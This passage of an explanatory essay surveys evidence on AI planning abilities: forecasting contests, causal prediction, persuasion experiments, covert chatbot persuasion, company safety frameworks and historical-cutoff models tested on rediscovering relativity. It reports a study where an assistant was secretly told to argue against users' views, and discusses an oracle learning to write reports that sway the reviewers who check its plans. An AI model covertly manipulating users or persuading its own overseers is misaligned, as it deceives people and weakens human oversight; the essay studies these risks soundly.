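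There are two serious objections. First, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likens the comparison to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges the weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Second, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, points out that entrants receive the market's current price with each market question. By 11 August, none of the 527 human and AI entrants had reliably beaten that price, so an entrant could do well on these questions mostly by copying it.

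A contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so here too adding weaker forecasters lowered accuracy.

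*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first place and half of the top ten in the Metaculus Cup in late August. The contest was still running, and de Neufville works with a company that enters a bot. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. These results put the best AI systems about level with those forecasters on ordinary questions.

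AI progress remains unusually hard for both human and AI forecasters to predict. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A planner that proposes new technology would often have to forecast developments that past trends predict badly.

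### Forecasting is not predicting the effect of an action

In Karnofsky's pseudocode, the prediction function takes an action as its input. A planner needs to know, for example, whether a project will reach its goal if the team pays for a professional video. An ordinary forecast predicts only whether the project will reach its goal, and even a perfect forecast of that kind can be useless for answering the planner's question.

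Suppose 100 ventures have good products and 100 have weak ones. Half of the good ones and a tenth of the weak ones will reach their goals, with or without a video. But founders with good products are more confident, so 80 of them pay for a video, compared with 20 of the others. Of the 100 ventures with a video, 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 succeed. Of the 100 without one, 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18 succeed.

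A forecaster who gives ventures with a video a 42% chance is exactly right. A planner who concludes that videos more than double the chance of success is wrong, because if all 200 ventures made a video, 30% would succeed, the same as if none did. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference:

P(success | video) = 42%, but P(success | do(video)) = 30%.

The "do" means that somebody makes the video regardless of how good the product is.

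Alexander describes narrowing the gap by forecasting each combination of relevant circumstances separately, then comparing cases that differ only in the action. In the example, that means comparing good products with other good products. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI could do it with little compute. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster overlooks a circumstance that matters.

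There is little direct evidence on how well AI answers such questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on "if X happens, how likely is Y?" questions about a year earlier, and it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions. Even these questions, like the 42% above, are only about what tends to occur together.

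The effects of actions are hard to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. Allen and McDonald similarly had language models make business decisions in management simulations in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026). According to a summary by Csaszar and colleagues, the models did better than human decision-makers. This result is evidence that models can choose actions well when software computes the consequences, but a real competitor might respond in a way the simulation's designers never considered.

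### Somebody still has to think of the options

Allen and McDonald's paper appeared in *Strategy Science*, which devoted a special issue in 2026 to AI and strategy. The introductory essay, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, extends Pearl's work to sort strategic thinking into four levels:

1. Predicting what will happen if present trends continue.
2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as spending more on marketing.
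3. Judging an action that the firm has never tried, by analogy with other cases. Apple's success with its own smartphone chips, for example, suggested that designing its own laptop chips would work too.
4. Working out a new theory of how something could succeed, which creates options that nobody had on the table.

The Kickstarter tournament belongs on the first level. The founders had already invented the products, set the funding goals and written the pitches, and the models only had to choose between them. Csaszar and colleagues accept this limit and say their evidence supports an AI advantage in evaluating ventures. Their evidence does not settle the claim by strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger that innovative strategies come from original theories more than from data.

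The essay reports that models can already write strategic proposals as plausible as those of experienced professionals. Plausible proposals can still fail, so this is much weaker evidence of forecasting ability than a forecast that came true.

The tournament does not show that a planner could make up for mediocre ideas by generating thousands of them and ranking them. The founders wrote their pitches to attract backers, not to rank highly with Gemini, whereas a planner's search can select options that its own predictor overrates, as happened in one test of Ataraxos. A model that correctly ranks 79% of pairs of human projects could be much less accurate on the ideas such a search selects.

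### A reason to remove people

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which an organisation adds a human check to a machine forecast that was better without it. An organisation that judges its decisions only by forecast accuracy would then have a reason to remove the human. Doing so would also save time and salaries, and a firm that kept the check might fall behind a rival that did not.

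*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organisations will hand decisions to AI where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Sales forecasts are easy to score for accuracy, but the manager who checks a forecast may also notice that the plan behind it is illegal or would bankrupt a supplier, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that. A test on 30 projects is also unlikely to reveal an error that happens once in a thousand decisions, even though that error might matter most.

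Each model writes an analysis before it chooses, and Csaszar and colleagues see this as a safeguard because people can inspect and debate the analysis. That helps only if the analysis reflects how the model reached its answer, and the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does.

An organisation could leave the machine's forecast unaltered and still require a person to approve the action. The tournament measured only the accuracy of predictions, so its results are no reason to drop that approval. A manager under pressure to cut costs may treat them as one anyway.

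## Persuading people better than debaters and canvassers do

Many plans, unlike forecasts, require changing people's opinions, because somebody must vote for a law, grant a permit or give money. Yudkowsky's list therefore includes planning how to persuade someone. Researchers have mostly tested whether an AI can do the persuading itself, which is a related but different skill.

Older models debated about as well as experienced humans. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Newer models do much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people in all four of its experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

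### The contest

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement). They then had a text chat with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or a machine, and rated the position again. The chat typically lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. If people who start at 40 end at 41 in the control group and at 54 after talking to an AI, the effect is 13 points.

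The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Group | Who they were | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | The 87 best performers from a contest with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
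| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every row puts the AI's own effect at just under 13 points.

This is an unusually strong human baseline. The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, so they could pick ones that suited them, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations before and earned £140 an hour in the study. The most persuasive person in each of the three skilled groups won £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more for every conversation in which they came closer to the AI.

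Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments and found nobody who was clearly more persuasive than the AI. The best, a debater who had received extra coaching, scored 9.9 points, while the AI scored 13.9 in those experiments. Among participants who initially disagreed with a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

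People can change an answer on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

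### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

The AI wrote far more than anyone else. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out how much length and speed mattered, the researchers delayed each AI reply by about 92 seconds and told the models to keep their messages as short as the debaters'.

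The models followed the second instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the next day's target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

Suppose the target average is 50 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60. The new target for the rest is (50 − 24)/0.6, or about 43 words. By the end, the slowed-down AI was averaging 55 words a message.

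The strongest human group in the experiment was a set of debaters who had trained against the AI. The unrestricted AI beat them by 4.1 points, but the slowed-down AI only tied with them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the restriction worked mainly by cutting the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI had to be brief, they thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. Their enjoyment and their sense that it understood them fell only about half as much.

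The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that speed and length matter. The restriction changed the messages' length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The debaters' results also fit the claims theory poorly. After training, they made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Evidently people get more out of each claim or have some other strength that the count doesn't capture. Conversations in which the human persuaders said they had relied on stories or sympathetic listening, the obvious candidates, were no more persuasive than the ones in which they had relied on facts.

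Whether the claims were true made little difference to how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the total number of claims did. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants had no good way of knowing which kind they were talking to.

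### When a person does the talking

A planning oracle would tell its user what to say in these conversations rather than hold them itself. Part of the second experiment comes close to testing this.

Forty-three of the elite debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said. Then they argued the same positions again with new participants and no help.

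They gained 1.0 point, with a range of uncertainty from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing at all. They did change how they argued. Their messages were 19% longer and contained about half as many claims again. In the first experiment they had trailed the AI by 6.0 points, and now they trailed it by 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

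Much of the AI's advantage was therefore lost when a human did the talking. The AI could look up and write out facts faster than anyone can type, and it had no technique that a clever person could learn in eight hours. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take more than eight and a half minutes. Six such replies would take 52 minutes, but the whole conversation usually lasted 14.

That is mildly reassuring about an oracle that only advises, but the protection depends on users having to write their own messages. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text from a chatbot. Outside a laboratory, a campaign worker can paste an oracle's reply into a message and send it under a human name, so it reaches the voter at full length and almost full speed. In text, at least, copying and pasting could be all that separates a system that plans the persuasion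 from one that carries it out. Speech is different, because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes and few listeners would sit through six speeches of that length.

The coaching also left out most of what a good adviser would do. A plan for persuading someone has to settle who should speak, when, and about what, and the models in these experiments decided none of this. The debaters had picked the political topics, and the researchers arranged the conversations and chose the models' strategy. For the political conversations they told the models to supply information, because that approach had worked best in earlier trials. For the donations they told Claude to explain what a gift would achieve, because earlier work had found that dense information is less effective at getting people to act. The models carried out both strategies extremely well. The experiments didn't test whether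 a model could work out for itself which strategy suited which purpose, without a record of thousands of earlier conversations. That ability is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

### How long it lasts

In September 2026 the researchers wrote to everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people from the political experiments rated their positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the canvassers nor the AI any longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

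How long the persuasive effect needs to last depends on the plan. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before a referendum needs it to last a few days. A government that wants the public to tolerate a new tax for ten years would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or whether people become harder to persuade each time.

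### Eight weeks of hints

The closest thing to a test of repeated persuasion is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built an AI assistant with web search, voice input and other common features, and paid 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into groups. In one group, the assistant was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation and at most once per session. The other groups kept the normal assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these other groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

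If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert hints would have moved about 1% of them to the chatbot's side, compared with 21% for the one open conversation. The 1% effect could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6% to 3.7%. On a more sensitive measure that combines three questions, the hints probably did have an effect, but it was only about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

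These percentages refer to votes, so they are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points, which measure how strongly people agree. Velez and colleagues also report their results on a scale from 1 to 5, which can be roughly converted to points out of 100 by dividing by its 4-unit range. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on that scale, or about 12 points, almost exactly what the AI achieved in the British experiments. The covert campaign moved them about 1 point. The participants in the American study knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the large effects in Britain probably did not depend on people mistaking the AI for a human.

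The covert chatbot was weak partly because it seldom got to make its case, raising basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of its users had come across the subject, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's daily news page and a list of suggested topics to the home screen. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw a mention of it. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances, since abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%.

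Rarity explains only part of the result, as a short calculation shows. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of getting at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. The average effect across the whole group was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). If the people who never got a message were unaffected, the effect on those who did was

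0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07,

and the open conversation achieved 0.36. So the message itself was weak too. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to 54 words, a quarter of what the open chatbot wrote about it. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey, since it looked larger among people whose conversation had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours.

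Although the chatbot was instructed to be subtle, its users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. A company that pushed harder would presumably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

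Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people rarely start long political conversations with chatbots in ordinary life. In the last week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. Their argument is a good one for elections but much weaker for planning oracles, because someone using a planning oracle has raised the subject, wants a full answer and intends to read it.

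A smaller test within the same study supports this distinction. During the first month, the researchers gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions to speak well of social media, then paid everyone to discuss social media with their assistant. The hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert campaign on basic income. The topics differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the basic income campaign's small effect was due less to its secrecy than to people usually talking about other things.

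### Persuading one person to do something hard

The participants in these experiments had volunteered for paid research and had little at stake. They gave up a few pence or clicked a different number on a scale. Yudkowsky's phrase was about persuading "someone", but a planner's user will often need to persuade one particular person, and none of these experiments tests whether an AI can win over, for example, a regulator who has to sign a permit or a chief executive who has to give up a merger.

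An average effect of 13 points is of limited use to a planner that needs to persuade one particular person. About half of the participants who initially opposed the AI's position still did not support it after the conversation, even though they were strangers with no reason to resist. A campaign can be content with persuading the other half, but a plan that depends on one official's signature fails if that official is not persuaded. The official would also hear opposing arguments from colleagues, lawyers and perhaps their own AI, whereas the participants heard from only one persuader.

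Persuasion often depends on who is speaking. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not hold against a friend or family doctor the listener already trusts. They also did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and every conversation was in writing. A good human adviser might put most of their effort into finding the right person to make the request, and then arranging for that person to meet the listener in person. An AI might be excellent at this kind of advice, but the experiments did not test it.

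Skill at persuading one kind of audience also doesn't guarantee skill with another. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which it told models to manipulate participants' decisions about money and health. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that success in one area did not predict success in another, and that the models did worst on health. A test of whether an AI could talk a bank's risk committee into a bad loan should therefore use something that resembles a risk committee rather than opinions about British policy.

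### What the companies' safety rules cover

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and what they will do if they find one. OpenAI and Google now treat persuasion quite differently in their frameworks.

OpenAI's first framework, issued in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and it states that persuasion does not meet the criteria. According to the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI will handle persuasion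 through other measures, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and investigations of people who misuse them. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators.

Persuasion has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. It divides each of the other three into tiers of increasing danger but sets no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. In August 2026, OpenAI announced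 that it was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the events that led to that decision involved hacking.

Google, by contrast, has set a threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google calls this threshold exploratory too and warns that it may change substantially. But it does test models for this ability, and it tested Gemini 3 Pro using the methods from its nine studies.

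OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers begin to favor one side. Monitoring after release helps much less when a company first uses a model internally. By the time the public can talk to the model, it may have spent months advising the people who decide whether to release it.

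Both companies also treat manipulation mainly as misuse, in which a person uses a model to manipulate the public. Google places its threshold in the misuse section of its framework, and the examples in OpenAI's newer document are influence operations and election interference. Each company deals separately with models that deceive people or evade monitoring. Neither category clearly covers an AI that uses arguments to persuade its own reviewers to approve something, since it could do this without hiding anything or being misused.

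### Persuading the people who check the plan

Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their introduction that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the people whose job is to audit it. This is the main reason to care about persuasion in a planning oracle, because a report on a complicated plan is much like the conversations in which AI did best. Such a report is long and full of factual claims, and the reader has asked for it. An oracle that learns from which of its plans get approved may come to write reports that win approval, even if no one built it to manipulate people.

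Reviewers would have more time than the participants, could demand sources, and would usually know the subject. The experiments give only modest support for relying on that knowledge as a defense. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more. But the participants were members of the public, and a structural engineer reading a plan for a bridge might resist much better.

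Making reviewers wait before approving a plan would help less than the ten-month figures suggest. In the test with social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks, and few organisations would delay an urgent plan for longer than that. Any fading after the reviewers sign would come too late to change their decision.

They could also insist on short reports. When the researchers made the AI write both briefly and slowly, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, but they did not test brevity alone. Ten points is still what the world's best debaters achieved after two days of coaching. A fifty-word report would also leave out most of the facts a reviewer needs to check.

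## Rediscovering relativity from the evidence Einstein had

Yudkowsky described the scientific task as solving original problems by looking over experimental data "like Einstein did". Ordinary language models' training data already covers relativity, so researchers can instead train a model only on what people knew before a discovery, then see whether it makes the discovery.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's November 1915 theory that explains gravity as a curvature of space and time. Several teams began building models with historical cutoffs in 2026, according to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature in *Nature*.

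Five researchers published a stricter procedure, the Einstein Test, in May 2026:

1. The developers tell the testers how they built their system and how it learns.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough that the developers have not prepared for, and collects what people knew before it. The system may learn from this collection and nothing else.
3. The testers describe a problem that scientists of the time could not solve. They must not stress clues whose importance became obvious only later.
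4. The system may ask for experiments. The experts supply the result if people could have done the experiment at the time.

The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The proposal doesn't specify how much time and money the system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The standard is very high, since most physicists of 1911 would have failed. But the test is easier than real research in one respect, because the graders already have the right answer.

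### What a 1911 cutoff gives away

*LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retraces Einstein's route to general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. In 1912 he saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces and turned to a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. They soon came very close to the right equations, but dropped them because Grossmann wrongly concluded that they failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by two years.

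By 1911 the equivalence principle, the founding idea of general relativity, had been in print for about three years, so a model that passed Hassabis's test would have had it in its training data. Completing the theory from there would still be a great achievement, but Einstein was not the only person capable of it. In the autumn of 1915 he worked frantically because the mathematician David Hilbert was trying to solve the same problem. A cutoff at the end of 1906, before the principle was published, would be a much harder test.

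### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

The main evidence against Newton's theory of gravity was the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury's elliptical orbit comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the unexplained part takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree.

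General relativity predicts an extra shift in every orbit of

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

*G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun and *c* the speed of light. For Mercury, *a* (half the length of the ellipse) is 57.91 million km, and *e* (how stretched the ellipse is) is 0.2056. The combination GM/c² comes to 1.477 km, so the calculation is short:

- The top is 6π × 1.477 km ≈ 27.84 km.
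- The bottom is 57.91 million km × (1 − 0.2056²) ≈ 55.46 million km.
- Dividing gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit.
- Mercury completes about 415.2 orbits in a century, and 415.2 × 0.1035 ≈ 43.

The formula contains no number that Einstein could adjust, so the match is impressive. But people who started from the 43 arcseconds reached different conclusions. Astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 from disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, so they guessed that another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall instead proposed a small change to Newton's law. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ, a nearly circular orbit shifts by about πδ radians each time round. Matching Mercury requires δ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which makes the exponent 2.00000016. The Moon's motion later ruled this out. In 1898 a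 German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula as Einstein's, but he reached it through a faulty argument about gravity travelling at the speed of light.

Physicists now compare many theories of gravity by means of two numbers. Roughly, γ measures how much a mass curves space, and β measures how far the combined gravity of several masses departs from simple addition. Mercury's predicted shift is the result above multiplied by

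(2 + 2γ − β) / 3.

In general relativity γ and β are both 1, so this factor is 1. It is also 1 for any other pair in which β = 2γ − 1, such as γ = 0 and β = −1, so measuring this factor alone cannot determine both γ and β.

The bending of starlight by the Sun provides the missing measurement, because it is proportional to (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0, the bending is half what general relativity predicts. Einstein's early calculation also gave this smaller figure, as Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, recounted on the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026. Clouds and then war prevented the first eclipse expeditions from measuring the bending, and Einstein had corrected his mistake by the time a British team confirmed the larger figure in 1919. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have data on Mercury's orbit but not this result.

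### Models with old libraries

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.29-billion-parameter language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then described to it observations that physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment. He hoped that it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity.

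According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905. It did not develop the idea further. Most of its attempts failed, and it generally imitated the phrasing of old physics texts without working out how the phenomena were connected.

Some of Hla's models were also trained on text written after the 1900 cutoff. One version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, had extra training on physics texts up to 1905. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text written after 1900, though Hla also trained a version without it. The extra years matter because a model trained on physics up to 1905 could have picked up the idea of pulses from J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, who suggested in 1903 that a wave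 of light might consist of separate bright specks.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. General relativity dates from well before 1931, so Talkie cannot be used for Hassabis's test. They suggest later ideas as targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

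So far they have reported simpler tests. One measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to Talkie. The surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In another, models trained on the old text were given a few examples of Python, a programming language invented sixty years after their cutoff, and had to write new programs. The few correct programs were all one line long or small changes to the examples. For instance, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

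Levine and his co-authors also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on web pages. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of old text from those of small size. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. It was about as good as its twin at basic language and arithmetic. Bad scans probably explain part of the remaining difference. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

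### How the present leaks in

Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their own results contradict this. Talkie has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern text can get into the collection when a library catalogue gives the wrong date for a book or an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues ran a program to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Newer transcription software reads old pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

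Even a very good filter may leave too much modern text. If one token in 10,000 of Talkie's text is modern and the filter removes 99% of these, about 260,000 modern tokens remain, roughly the length of two novels. A single paragraph about curved space could spoil a test on relativity.

Modern ideas can also enter when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and his co-authors first taught Talkie using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to chat with it. After this kind of grading, an earlier, smaller Talkie wrote in the style of a web list.

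In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a modern model and disguise the problem instead, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms. This allows tests of much stronger models, but a strong model may still recognise the discovery, just as a physicist would recognise Einstein's elevator under another name.

Leakage casts doubt only on successes, and neither project has reported a clear one. For now, the models' small size is the more serious problem. Even the older Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters as Talkie and was trained on nearly 60 times as much text. Levine and his co-authors think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. There may not be enough old text to train anything like a leading model this way, unless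 developers find methods that let models learn much more from each page.

### Was the evidence enough?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the current kind of language model cannot make discoveries like Einstein's. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general rules in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling. He grants that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with those assumptions itself.

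Zahavy mainly argues that the data gave no reason to look for a new theory. Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds per century were an error of about 8 parts in 100 million in the planet's total motion around the Sun. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding the hypothetical planet Vulcan would have been an easier repair than rebuilding space and time. According to Zahavy, Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining how it feels to fall, and language models have no physical experience to use in this way. He suggests giving them interactive simulations of the physical world.

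Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that Einstein began with principles and did not build his theory from data about Mercury. But they see no fundamental limit on AI creativity and think any system that can search widely can easily produce new ideas. They argue that AI instead lacks a sense of which strange idea deserves years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from.

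Both accounts make Einstein's evidence look thinner than it was. He told a friend in 1907 that he hoped his new work on gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1915 he turned against his earlier equations partly because they failed to do so. More importantly, evidence can suggest a new theory without contradicting the old one. An object's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Newton's theory gives no reason for the two to be equal, yet experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. If a theory makes their ratio equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of its landing within a billionth of 1 is about 2 in a billion. A theory that requires equality makes that result certain, so the measurement favours it by a factor of 500 million. But the measurement equally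 favours Newton's theory with equality added as an extra rule. The evidence strongly suggested that the equality needed explaining, but not that the explanation was curved space.

Brown thinks so little evidence could be enough for AI. General relativity needs the finite speed of light, the symmetry behind it, and the equivalence principle. These leave only a limited number of options, and many copies of a model could follow all of them. If a theorist had to make ten choices with three options each, there would be 59,049 combinations, which a large AI company could easily explore. Judging each one correctly is harder. Einstein and Grossmann had found the right path and abandoned it because of an error, and copies of one model might all make the same error.

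Brown seems to have become more optimistic since *How Far Are We From An AI Einstein?* (Patel, 2025), where he said that inventing general relativity might be the last thing language models learn to do. He still calls the theory an extreme case, and says that physicists have spent a century trying to repeat Einstein's success by thought alone, mostly without success.

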